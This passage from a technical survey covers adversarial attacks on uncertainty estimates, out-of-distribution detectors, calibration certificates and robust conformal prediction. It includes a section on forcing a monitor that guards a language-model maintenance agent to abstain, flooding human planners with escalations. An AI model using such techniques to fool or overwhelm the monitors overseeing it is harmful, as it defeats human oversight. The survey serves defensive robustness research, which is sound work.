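| DDNet | 63.7 / 27.9 | 68.6 / 86.3 | 49.0 / 45.4 | 37.1 / 81.5 |
| EvNet | 53.2 / 54.9 | 58.9 / 92.9 | 29.4 / 96.6 | 38.6 / 77.9 |

Adversarial training mostly moved errors between familiar and unfamiliar images. PriorNet trained on label attacks called nearly everything familiar, so its answers were guaranteed correct for almost every familiar image and for no unfamiliar one. Averaged over the two groups, the other three models scored between 47% and 63% after adversarial training, while a model that called everything familiar would score 50%. The same three models scored between 76% and 78% after training on random noise. However, the test favours noise training because the smoothing it uses also feeds the model noisy images.

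A guarantee can also apply to a wrong verdict. With ordinary training, PostNet misidentified 74.9% of familiar images as unfamiliar, and the certificate guaranteed that small changes to those images would not correct the mistake.

Adversarial training made labels more robust, but it did not help any of the models detect label attacks. Pandey and colleagues found a related conflict on CIFAR-100. Under a simple one-step attack, an evidential model's vacuity stayed low even as its accuracy fell. A stronger penalty on wrong evidence raised the vacuity of attacked images but reduced accuracy. Adversarial training worked poorly unless they added a term that restored the missing gradient.

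### EV-AT

Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, trained a Dirichlet model to give attacked images the right label but a higher uncertainty than clean ones. To succeed, an attacker then had to change the label while keeping the uncertainty low. They found that such adaptive attacks took more computation than attacks on Monte Carlo dropout or on ordinary adversarial training. More recently, *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) applies Dirichlet uncertainty to CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

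Evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), which Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, introduced in July 2026, is designed for selective prediction. Each training update has three steps:

1. Compute the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters for a clean image.
2. Use PGD to find the change within the budget that moves these logarithms furthest.
3. Adjust the weights to lower a sum of two terms, the evidential loss on the clean image and the distance between the clean and attacked logarithms.

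The logarithms are useful because applying softmax to them gives the predicted probabilities. If an attack changes each logarithm by at most ρ, the sum S changes by a factor of at most e^ρ and each class probability by a factor of at most e^(2ρ). For ρ = 0.1, S can increase by at most about 11% and each class probability by at most about 22%. The entropy then changes little, and only inputs near the rejection threshold can cross it. These bounds do not certify robustness, because nothing guarantees that ρ will be small for a new image.

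At test time, the system rejects an input if the entropy of the predicted probabilities is too high. Sournac and colleagues describe EV-AT as pushing attacked images towards higher entropy, so that the system rejects them. No term in the loss directly rewards higher entropy. The second term trains the network to match its prediction on an attacked image to its prediction on the clean one, including the confidence. Entropy probably rises because, when an attack can switch the predicted class between two options, the network can keep the clean and attacked predictions close by being less confident in both.

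Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT with six other forms of adversarial training. They scored selective prediction by the AUGRC, the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage and multiplied here by 100. Lower is better. For an error rate e, random ranking scores 100 × e/2 and perfect ranking 100 × e²/2. These are results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and one of four kinds of image augmentation:

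| Training method | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUGRC, no attack | AUGRC, AutoAttack | AUGRC, 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.1% | 3.09 | 12.20 | 15.54 |
| TRADES-AWP | 56.4% | 3.57 | 11.17 | 13.41 |
| IKL-AT | 55.9% | 4.73 | 12.14 | 14.06 |
| EV-AT | 56.5% | 2.64 | 10.42 | 13.14 |

TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT both train the network to give similar predictions for clean and attacked images. IKL-AT was nearly four points more accurate under attack than ordinary adversarial training, but its confidence scores separated right from wrong answers less well on clean images. Averaged over all four augmentations and both clean and attacked images, its accuracy was higher (69.9% against 68.1%) but its AUGRC was slightly worse (8.00 against 7.85). This qualifies Ledda and colleagues' suggestion that users can rely on existing robust models without a separate defence for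 uncertainty. EV-AT improved both averages, with an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUGRC of 6.52.

EV-AT trains against an attack on the evidence, but its test attacks, AutoAttack and PGD with 20 or 100 steps, are all designed to change the label. None is designed to produce wrong answers with low entropy or right answers with high entropy.

AutoAttack made the rejection task easier. With another of the augmentations, EV-AT's entropy separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.84 on clean images and 0.96 under AutoAttack. This is probably because AutoAttack's standard code returns the original image when it fails to change the label, so answers that remain correct keep their original confidence. PGD returns an altered image whether or not the label changes. Although PGD is weaker at changing labels, it worsened every method's AUGRC more than AutoAttack did.

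EV-AT's lead over TRADES-AWP on attacked images nearly disappears under PGD, with scores of 13.14 against 13.41, and 13.16 against 13.28 with the other augmentation. Most of its remaining advantage comes from clean images. Sournac and colleagues used the same entropy rule for every method in the PGD comparison. Under that rule, EV-AT's AUGRC on clean images rises from 2.64 to 2.85 while the other methods' figures don't change, so EV-AT's other figures probably relied on a different score.

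An adaptive test could mostly reuse existing methods. Testers could use PGD+, from the 2024 tests of Bayesian networks, to lower the entropy of wrong answers. They could also run an underconfidence attack by pushing right answers towards equal class probabilities, as Ledda and colleagues did, and then count how many the system rejects.

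## Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks whether an input resembles the training data before anyone relies on the model's answer. Attacks on ensembles, DUQ and Dirichlet models showed that general uncertainty measures do this poorly under attack. Purpose-built detectors mostly fail under attack too. Training them on attacked inputs helps, but how much depends on the strength of the attack and on which unfamiliar images the test uses.

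### How a confidence score becomes a detector

The simplest detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), rejects every input whose softmax confidence is below a threshold. Most others try to improve the score:

- ODIN divides the logits by a large temperature, typically 1,000, after nudging every pixel slightly in the direction that raises confidence. The nudge tends to help familiar images more than unfamiliar ones.
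- Outlier exposure trains the network to give every class the same probability on images from a large collection of unrelated photographs. Confidence-calibrated classifiers do the same with synthetic images near the edge of the training data.
- The Mahalanobis detector uses the distance mentioned earlier, between an input's internal features and those typical of the nearest class.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, use traffic signs to explain why an attacker would target the detector and not the classifier behind it. A mailbox isn't a traffic sign, so the classifier has no correct label for it, and fooling the classifier achieves nothing while the detector still rejects the image. In an overconfidence attack, a small change gets the mailbox past the detector. The classifier then labels it as some kind of sign, perhaps a stop sign,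 and the car acts on that label. An underconfidence attack alters a real stop sign until the detector rejects it, and the car may then drive on even though the classifier would have classified the sign correctly.

### Raising confidence is usually enough

In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested ODIN and a confidence-calibrated classifier on networks trained on CIFAR-10. They set each threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Without an attack, ODIN caught more than 78% of the images in every unfamiliar dataset. The calibrated classifier caught 83.5% of the photographs from ImageNet and 88.3% of those from VOC12.

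The attack used 100 steps of PGD to make the network confident in a randomly chosen class. Its objective contained nothing specific to either detector, but both reject inputs for low confidence, so raising confidence was often enough. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each detector missed:

| Source of the images | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Calibrated, 8/255 | Calibrated, 16/255 |
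|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 97.4 | 46.4 | 47.5 |
| VOC12 | 74.4 | 97.4 | 47.1 | 47.2 |
| Internet photographs | 81.6 | 98.7 | 42.5 | 45.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6 | 99.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Random noise | 0 | 4.2 | 20.9 | 21.9 |

The calibrated classifier never missed more than 47.5%, but that figure probably overstates its robustness. Doubling the attack's budget barely changed the result, and even an attack that could change the input without limit fell far short of 100%. Both results are signs of gradient masking, and Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the network's gradients gave the attack too little information.

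ODIN's success with random noise was also fragile. It held on a DenseNet, but on a different network nearly all the attacked noise images evaded detection.

Ordinary adversarial training didn't solve the problem, because it covered only inputs close to familiar images. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against changes of up to 8/255, PGD moved 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images into the target class. Starting from random noise, it succeeded 87.9% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.86.

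### Training on attacked inputs of both kinds

Sehwag and colleagues responded by adding an eleventh class, "background", and training the network on attacked images from CIFAR-10 and one other dataset. With only 5,000 ImageNet photographs in the background class, the attack's success rate on ImageNet images fell from 44.9% to 7.4%.

Chen and colleagues' method, ALOE, needs no extra class. It combines adversarial training with outlier exposure and chooses the network's weights θ to minimise

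average over familiar (x, y) of max over δ of [−log F(x + δ)ᵧ] + λ · average over unfamiliar x of max over δ of [C(F(x + δ))].

F gives the class probabilities, y is the correct label, δ is a change within the budget, and λ is a weight, set to 0.5. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second term uses C(F) = −(1/K) Σ log Fₖ, which is lowest when all K classes have the same probability. With ten classes, C is 2.30 for equal probabilities and 4.15 when one class has 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. PGD searches for the change that makes the network most confident about an unfamiliar image, and training then lowers that confidence.

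The test attack used ten steps of PGD to raise the entropy of predictions on familiar images and lower it on unfamiliar ones, so that the detector would mistake each kind for the other. The results below are for CIFAR-10, averaged over six unfamiliar datasets. The last two columns show how many unfamiliar images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Method | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, 1/255 | AUROC, 4/255 | Accepted, no attack | Accepted, 1/255 |
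|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.6% | 10.3% | 0.1% | 51.7% | 100.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.5% | 25.1% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial training | 87.2% | 66.7% | 48.0% | 67.0% | 98.4% |
| Both, but attacking only familiar images | 97.8% | 78.4% | 59.2% | 10.5% | 88.9% |
| ALOE | 98.3% | 91.3% | 75.5% | 5.5% | 54.0% |
| ALOE with ODIN | 98.6% | 92.7% | 78.8% | 4.5% | 41.6% |

Changing images by a single brightness step ruined the performance of outlier exposure, which had been nearly perfect. ALOE recovered most of the lost AUROC, and the fourth row shows that much of this gain came from attacking the unfamiliar training images. ALOE barely lowered classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by under four percentage points on CIFAR-100.

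The acceptance rates are less encouraging. ALOE with ODIN still accepted 42% of unfamiliar images when the attack was limited to the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, and 88.5% when CIFAR-100 was the familiar dataset. The true rates may be higher, because the attack targeted the plain softmax output rather than ODIN's own score.

### Two meanings of "robust"

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* that researchers use "adversarial robustness" to mean two things. Some attack the classifier and check whether the detector flags the altered image, while others attack the detector itself.

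Researchers can disagree about whether detectors should flag images that were slightly altered to fool a classifier. Chen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images by one brightness step, and the detectors flagged only 4% to 13% of them. Chen's group considered this correct because a barely altered photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, but Lorenz and colleagues would count it as a failure.

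They tested 16 post-hoc detectors, which work on a finished network without retraining it, against four attacks on the classifier. Two of the attacks show the range of outcomes. PGD pushes an image deep into a wrong class, while DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The table gives the AUROC for four of the detectors on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with PGD budgets of 8/255 and 4/255:

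| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.6% | 86.9% | 4.1% | 60.8% |
| ODIN | 33.3% | 84.0% | 0.9% | 65.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.5% | 79.6% | 99.95% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.7% | 85.8% | 95.2% | 65.1% |

On ImageNet, PGD made the network so confident that MSP and ODIN nearly always rated attacked images as more familiar than clean ones. The Mahalanobis detector detected PGD attacks almost perfectly but did no better than guessing against DeepFool. None of the 16 detectors scored above 66% against DeepFool on the ResNet-50.

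These attacks all targeted the classifier, so the good Mahalanobis results are weak evidence of how the detector would fare against an attacker who knows about it. When Chen and colleagues attacked the Mahalanobis score directly, a perturbation budget of 1/255 cut its AUROC for recognising unfamiliar images from 88.5% to 32.5%. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports a similar contrast on jet-engine sensor data, where a Mahalanobis detector stopped a fixed attack completely but failed about half the time against an adaptive one.

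Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing: strong standard attacks, realistic models and datasets, planned countermeasures, and adaptive attacks. They want every new detector to be tested on at least the first level, and they don't see the last as the ultimate goal of out-of-distribution detection. That is reasonable for a detector meant to catch accidents, such as a camera pointed at the wrong thing, but one meant to stop attackers needs to be tested against adaptive attacks.

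### A detector attacked through its own score

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, did run attacks on their detector's own score. The detector, AROS, works in four steps:

1. Adversarial training produces a classifier, whose internal features AROS keeps.
2. AROS fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features and draws improbable points from it. These stand in for unfamiliar inputs, so the method needs no extra images.
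3. The features pass through a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer in which a state z changes over time according to dz/dt = h(z). Training encourages familiar and stand-in features to settle at stable equilibria, points to which the state returns after a small disturbance.
4. A final layer keeps the two groups' equilibria apart and outputs the probability that the input is unfamiliar.

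In the simplest case, dz/dt = −2(z − z*), where z* is the equilibrium. A disturbance of 0.1 shrinks to 0.1 × e⁻², or about 0.014, after one unit of time. The underlying theorem applies only to small enough disturbances and doesn't give that limit in terms of pixel values, so AROS has no certificate for a given image.

The attacks raised the score of familiar images and lowered that of unfamiliar ones, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. RODEO and ATOM are earlier detectors that were also trained on attacked inputs.

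| Detector | No attack | PGD, 1,000 steps | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% | 78.9% | 76.4% |
| RODEO | 75.6% | 37.8% | 35.9% | 32.3% |
| ALOE | 78.8% | 16.1% | 14.8% | 11.5% |
| ATOM | 94.2% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

ALOE did far worse here than in its designers' tests. Mirzaei and Mathis note that the original evaluation used a budget of only 1/255. The choice of unfamiliar images also matters, because CIFAR-100 closely resembles CIFAR-10. Even on scene photographs from the LSUN dataset, though, ALOE's AUROC at the larger budget was 50.7%, about the same as guessing.

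AROS's large lead calls for some caution because nearly all the robustness depends on how the differential-equation layer is trained. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced the stability terms in the training objective with a plain classification loss, the AUROC under PGD dropped from 80.1% to 17.6%. They acknowledge that such layers can suffer from exploding or vanishing gradients, a known cause of gradient masking, and they added the final layer partly to reduce that risk. The stronger attacks did more damage, as they should, but Mirzaei and Mathis ran all these tests themselves.

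A detector's measured performance can depend heavily on the threat model, as results for ATOM show. Yoon, Choi and colleagues tested how well it distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers (*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, 2022). Its AUROC was 99.6% without an attack and 99.2% under a black-box attack that changed each pixel of the house numbers by up to 0.01. Mirzaei and Mathis measured an AUROC of 4.7% on the same pair of datasets, using a white-box attack that altered both groups of images and could change each pixel by about three times as much.

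Yoon and colleagues also tested changes beyond a small pixel budget. They rotated, shifted, resized and slanted the house numbers, altered their colours, and used an image generator to produce new ones. In each case they searched for the version that the detector rated most familiar. ATOM's AUROC fell to 90.8% for the geometric changes and 61.6% for the generated images. Three detectors trained specifically against small pixel changes scored between 57% and 75% on the geometric changes. By contrast, another detector, CSI, scored 63.0% on small pixel changes and 94.0% on geometric changes, probably because its training included similar transformations.

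### Forced abstention

Most of these measures can miss the damage from an underconfidence attack, which can make a system with a fixed threshold reject nearly everything. Operators normally keep the threshold fixed, but AUROC covers every possible threshold, and the acceptance rates in the ALOE table use whichever threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, even while those images are under attack.

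Sehwag and colleagues demonstrated a related attack on Clarifai's commercial content-moderation model. They started with 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and random noise. Using about 3,000 queries per attack, they got the model to label them suggestive, explicit, gory or drug-related, with an average confidence of 0.7. Anyone who uploaded enough such images could keep human moderators busy reviewing safe content.

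Arunkumar and colleagues measured forced abstention directly. Their system, ConfGuard, protects a language-model agent that schedules maintenance for machines such as jet engines. A neural network reads the last 30 cycles of sensor data and predicts how many cycles of useful life remain. A monitor checks whether the prediction is plausible before the agent acts on it. If it isn't, the monitor abstains and a human planner decides.

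The monitor scores a new prediction by its distance from what the same machine's recent predictions imply, not by a learned measure of novelty. A machine can't regain life and normally loses one cycle of remaining life per cycle of use, so the monitor stores the last k predictions it accepted, subtracts from each the number of cycles that have passed since, and compares the new prediction with the median of the results.

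Suppose k is 3 and the stored predictions are 64, 61 and 61 cycles, made three, two and one cycles ago. Subtracting the cycles that have passed since each prediction gives 61, 59 and 60, with a median of 60. A new prediction of 58 scores 2, and one of 25 scores 35. The score also rises if the prediction's margin of error extends below zero, and the rule allows machines at the 125-cycle cap on predictions to stay there for a while. The researchers chose the threshold so that, on average, the monitor should escalate at most 5% of an unattacked machine's predictions.

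They then fitted a small change to the sensor data to push the score as high as possible. The monitor abstained on 96.1% of queries with k = 30, their main setting, and on 98.8% with k = 5. Without an attack, the k = 30 monitor had escalated 2.7% of predictions on the same simulated engines.

Arunkumar and colleagues assume that each escalation takes a planner half an hour and costs $45, so the attack would cost $43 per decision. On the same assumption, 1,000 decisions would take about 480 hours of planners' time under attack, compared with about 14 hours normally.

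Arunkumar and colleagues classify this as a failure of availability, not integrity. The agent orders no wrong maintenance because it is rarely able to order any, and the monitor works as designed. The system is vulnerable because it sends doubtful cases to people. A monitor that silently blocked them would avoid this problem, but they argue that nobody could deploy one, because an uncertain decision has to be sent somewhere.

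Arunkumar and colleagues offer no defence against attacks that force abstention, but argue that these attacks are easy to notice. An attacker who forces abstention gives up the secrecy that makes a false prediction dangerous. Operators also know roughly how often the monitor triggers on unattacked machines, so a much higher rate across the whole fleet is evidence of an attack. The researchers have not yet built or tested an alarm based on this rate, or a limit on how many cases each machine can escalate.

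The reply is convincing about deception, since planners would soon know that something was wrong. But their queue would be no shorter. Until someone stopped the attack, they would have to judge nearly every machine themselves, from sensor readings they could no longer trust.

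## Guarantees for calibration and for prediction sets

A certificate rules out every attack within its stated limits, which a failed attack can't do. Researchers have derived certificates for a model's confidence in a single answer and for prediction sets, which list several possible labels and contain the right one with a chosen probability. They have had less success certifying calibration error over a whole dataset. An adaptive attacker can't break a valid certificate but can usually find an attack outside its limits, because most of these certificates cover only small changes to the input.

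### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Kopetzki and colleagues used to take a majority vote over noisy copies of an input, can also average a model's score over those copies. Let s(x) be any score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a network gives to one class. The smoothed score is p = E[s(x + η)], where η is Gaussian noise that shifts every pixel value independently with standard deviation σ. If an attacker changes the input by an L2 length of at most r, the new smoothed score lies between

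Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Suppose p is 0.9, σ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and r is 0.25. Then r/σ is 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The lower limit is Φ(0.78) = 0.78 and the upper limit is Φ(1.78) = 0.96.

The formula comes from the worst case, a score that is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. If the score's average over the noise is 0.9, the input lies 1.28σ inside the boundary. Moving the input 0.5σ straight towards the boundary leaves it 0.78σ inside and lowers the average to 0.78. No other score with the same starting average can fall further. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues used this argument to certify labels in 2019, and Aounon Kumar and colleagues extended it to confidence in 2020.

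The argument assumes nothing about the network, so gradient masking can't distort the result and access to the weights doesn't help the attacker. The label also can't change as long as the lower limit for the top class stays above 0.5, which in the example holds up to r = 0.64.

A selective classifier can use these limits directly. Suppose it accepts answers with a smoothed confidence of at least 0.7, with σ and r as before. If the confidence it observes is 0.85 or more, the confidence before any attack must have been at least 0.7, and if it observes less than 0.51, the original must have been below 0.7. Between 0.51 and 0.85, an attack could have changed the decision. Accepting only answers above 0.85 stops every overconfidence attack within the budget, but also rejects many sound answers.

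The limits also hold for unfamiliar inputs. If a smoothed network is 0.50 confident that a mailbox is a stop sign, an attacker can raise that confidence to at most 0.69. The limits don't help if the network was already confident that the mailbox was a stop sign before the attack.

An L2 budget of 0.25, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only slightly more than one brightness step out of 255. This covers the one-step attack that ruined outlier exposure, but not the common budget of 8/255 per pixel, which allows an L2 length of up to 1.74.

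Nobody can compute the average exactly, so a system estimates it from noisy copies of the input and widens the limits to allow for sampling error. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, put the typical number of passes through the network at around 2,000 per input. They also state that the attacker may know the model but must not know the noise, which the system draws afresh for every query.

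Smoothing also works for models that predict a quantity. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) looks for the largest radius around the received input within which the averaged prediction differs from its value at that input by no more than a chosen amount.

### From single inputs to calibration error

Limiting how far each confidence can change doesn't directly limit calibration error over a dataset. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, set out to derive such a limit. They point out that operators of safety-critical systems monitor calibration and may withdraw a model when its calibration deteriorates, so an attacker could force a withdrawal without changing any predicted labels. In their tests, an attack with a budget of 2/255 raised the calibration error of a ResNet50 on ImageNet from 0.037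 to 0.472. For an adversarially trained version, the error rose from 0.090 to 0.135.

Their method needs two guarantees for every input, both of which smoothing can provide:

- No change within radius R alters the predicted label.
- No change within radius R moves the confidence outside known lower and upper limits.

With the labels fixed, the attacker can change the confidence in each answer but not whether it is right. This makes the worst case easy to find for the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The worst case occurs when every right answer has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong answer its highest. If one right and one wrong answer both start at 0.90, and the attacker can move each confidence only between 0.78 and 0.96, the Brier score can rise from 0.41 to at most 0.49.

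The ECE is harder to bound because the errors on right and wrong answers in the same bin partly cancel out. Suppose an attacker can set the confidence of a right answer anywhere from 0.62 to 0.75 and that of a wrong one anywhere from 0.50 to 0.68, and each bin is 0.1 wide. The Brier score is worst at 0.62 and 0.68, which puts both answers in one bin. Mean confidence there is 0.65 and accuracy is 0.5, so the ECE is 0.15. If the attacker instead raises the right answer's confidence to 0.70, that answer moves into the next bin. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are then 0.30 and 0.68, and the ECE is their average, 0.49.

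The attacker's best choice depends on how thousands of answers fall into the bins. Emde and colleagues write this choice as a mixed-integer program, with yes-or-no variables for each answer's bin and continuous variables for its exact confidence. Their numerical solver finishes within minutes.

The solver is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, so Emde and colleagues call their result approximate. A simpler search by gradient ascent gave values up to 0.2 lower on the same problem, so a weak search can badly understate the worst case. The calculation may also overstate it, because it lets every input reach its limits, which a real attack may be unable to do. The ECE figure is therefore an estimate of the worst case, unlike the Brier bound, which is a certificate.

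The table gives that estimate for CIFAR-10 models with nearly the best certified accuracy at each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that a model is guaranteed to classify correctly. Two of the training methods fine-tune the model on attacks against calibration.

| | R = 0.05 | R = 0.20 | R = 0.50 | R = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 83–86% | 74–78% | 56–59% | 35–38% |
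| Worst-case ECE, ordinary adversarial training | 0.109 | 0.278 | 0.493 | 0.564 |
| Worst-case ECE, training on Brier attacks | 0.100 | 0.271 | 0.413 | 0.521 |
| Worst-case ECE, training on ECE attacks | 0.101 | 0.272 | 0.422 | 0.471 |

Even the best bounds at the larger radii allow confidence to be off by more than 40 percentage points on average. They also cover only inputs whose labels are certified at the given radius, so they don't limit what an attacker can do to the rest. Training on calibration attacks helped mainly at radii of 0.5 and 1.0, and on ImageNet the gains were only 1–2%.

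For selective prediction, smoothing's limits on confidence for individual inputs are more useful than its limits on ECE, because a model with a low ECE can still rank wrong answers above correct ones.

*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation that noisy copies require. It bounds the calibration error under attack in each confidence bin by adding the calibration error on clean images, an allowance for sampling error, and L × R, where L is the steepest slope of the confidence among the images in the bin and R is the maximum size of the perturbation. For example, if the clean error is 0.05, the bin holds 185 images (which gives an allowance of 0.10), L is 2 and R is 0.1, the bound is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.35.

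Despite the name, this isn't a strict certificate, because Fillioux and colleagues measure the slope at the unaltered image, and the confidence may change faster nearby. A network with logits of (200, 0, 0), like the saturated one described earlier, has a slope of zero, so under the formula, its confidence couldn't change. The allowance for sampling error also doesn't cover right answers that an attack turns into wrong ones.

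The bounds held in 90–99% of bins under random noise and four attacks on the label, in tests of vision transformers on eight sets of medical images with a radius of 0.1. A sound bound with the chosen 5% error rate should hold in at least about 95% of bins. A ResNet-18's bounds held in as few as 23% of bins on three other sets, whose test images differed from the calibration images. None of the attacks targeted confidence. Fillioux and colleagues call their work an exploratory first step.

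### Prediction sets and how attacks break them

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels in place of a single confidence figure. A set with one label means the system has little doubt, and an operator can send larger sets to a person. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a target of 90%:

1. Set aside labelled images that the network didn't train on, called the calibration set.
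2. For each of them, record the score that the network gives to the correct label, such as its softmax probability.
3. Choose a threshold q that about 10% of these scores fall below.
4. For a new image, return every label with a score of at least q.

With 99 calibration images, q is the tenth-lowest score. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has a 10/100 probability of falling below q, so the set contains the correct label 90% of the time, a rate called coverage. The argument holds even for a poor network, although the sets must then be larger to reach the same coverage.

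An attacked image no longer comes from the same source as the calibration images, and the attacker can push the correct label's score below the threshold q. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) found that very small changes to the images cut the coverage of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network almost to zero. Coverage fell more slowly with smoothed scores, even without a certificate.

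The system can restore the guarantee by allowing for the worst possible drop in the score. In Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method, BinCP, a label's score is the share of noisy copies on which its probability passes a cutoff τ. They require a share of 0.60 and choose τ so that enough calibration images reach it. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, an attacker can lower a share of 0.60 to Φ(0.25 − 0.50) = 0.40, because Φ⁻¹(0.60) is 0.25. The system returns every label with a share of at least 0.40, so it still returns any correct label that would have reached 0.60 before the attack.

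Suppose five labels have shares of 0.75, 0.52, 0.43, 0.30 and 0.10. These needn't sum to 1, because several labels can pass the cutoff on the same copy. A threshold of 0.60 gives a set of one label, while 0.40 gives three. The system returns the larger set whether or not anyone has attacked the image.

### Smaller sets for less computation

The first smoothing-based method for prediction sets, published in 2021, averaged the scores over about 10,000 noisy copies of each input but ignored sampling error. When later researchers accounted for that error, the sets contained every label. CAS, a 2024 method, used the whole distribution of scores and did better, but its sets grew considerably with fewer than 2,000 copies. On ImageNet, with 2,000 copies and a 90% target, CAS's sets still contained all 1,000 labels.

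BinCP reduces computation in two ways. First, it needs fewer noisy copies, because each copy either passes the cutoff or doesn't, and error limits are tighter for yes-or-no results than for averages of arbitrary scores. About 150 copies were enough for small prediction sets on CIFAR-10. Second, the drop from 0.60 to 0.40 is the same for every input, so the system computes it once, whereas CAS needs a separate bound for each calibration or test image.

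Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduced the number of noisy copies to one. Their method, RCP1, applies the smoothing formula to coverage itself, which is an average over both inputs and noise, instead of estimating an average for each input. With r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, a system calibrated for 90% coverage using one noisy copy of each image keeps at least 78% coverage under attack. To guarantee 90% under attack, the system calibrates for 96%. These are the limits worked out earlier for a smoothed score of 0.9.

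Coverage varies between inputs, so extending the lower limit from single inputs to the average requires a proof. Because the limit is a convex function of p, its average over inputs is at least its value at the average p.

RCP1's sets were about as large as those BinCP produced with 64 to 128 copies. With a large vision transformer and a denoising model, RCP1 took 2 minutes 46 seconds to process 5,000 ImageNet images, while BinCP with 128 copies took almost six hours. But RCP1's sets vary more from one noise draw to the next, and its guarantee is weaker. BinCP ensures that a correct label covered before an attack stays covered, whereas RCP1 ensures this only on average over the noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that an attacker can break coverage if the noise is fixed.

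Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) use no noise in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*. They build the network so that no output can change by more than the L2 length of the change to the input. They compute the score by applying a sigmoid function with temperature T to the output, so an input change of length ε can change the score by at most ε/(4T). The system relaxes its threshold by this amount, which is 0.1 when ε = 0.02 and T = 0.05.

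| Method | Passes per input | L2 budget in tests | Set size | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BinCP | About 150 on CIFAR-10 | Around 0.25 | Smaller than with CAS | Fresh noise |
| RCP1 | 1 | Around 0.25 | Similar to BinCP with 64–128 passes | Fresh noise; holds on average over the noise |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | 1 | 0.02 | 111 of 1,000 labels on ImageNet | Specially built network |

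Massena and colleagues report that their Lipschitz-bounded method clearly outperformed CAS on ImageNet, with 111 labels per set against 1,000 and 0.012 seconds per image against 7.9. But they ran CAS with only 1,024 noisy copies, too few to give useful sets, and didn't compare against BinCP or RCP1. In the RCP1 paper's tests on CIFAR-10, at similarly small budgets, RCP1 gave smaller sets than the Lipschitz-bounded method, helped by a larger model.

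A budget of 0.02 is also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who has to save an ordinary image file can change at most 26 of its roughly 150,000 values, by one brightness step each. Even with this budget, the sets covered 97.4% of images, more than the required 90%.

Average set size can also be misleading. Zargarbashi and colleagues compare two methods. One returns a single label for half the images and all 1,000 labels for the rest, while the other always returns 100 labels. The first is far more useful, even though its average set size is about 500.

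Massena and colleagues also calculate how far coverage can fall if the operator keeps the ordinary sets. In doing so, they found a mistake in the proof for the 2021 method that had carried over into the proof for CAS. The mistake resembled overfitting, and they avoid it by using a separate set of images for the evaluation.

ProxC (Zargarbashi et al., 2026) brings similar savings to selective prediction. In its simplest form, the system accepts an answer if the confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. If the operator wants at most 5% of inputs to be both accepted and given a different label because of an attack, calibrating for 2.7% is enough when σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, since an attack can raise that rate to at most 5%.

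On ImageNet, full smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 passes per image. Zargarbashi and colleagues approved 56% with a single pass, plus 50 passes to choose the label. They count an error only when the attack changes the label, so an overconfidence attack that gets a doubtful wrong answer accepted without changing its label does not violate their guarantee.

### Calibrating on attacked images

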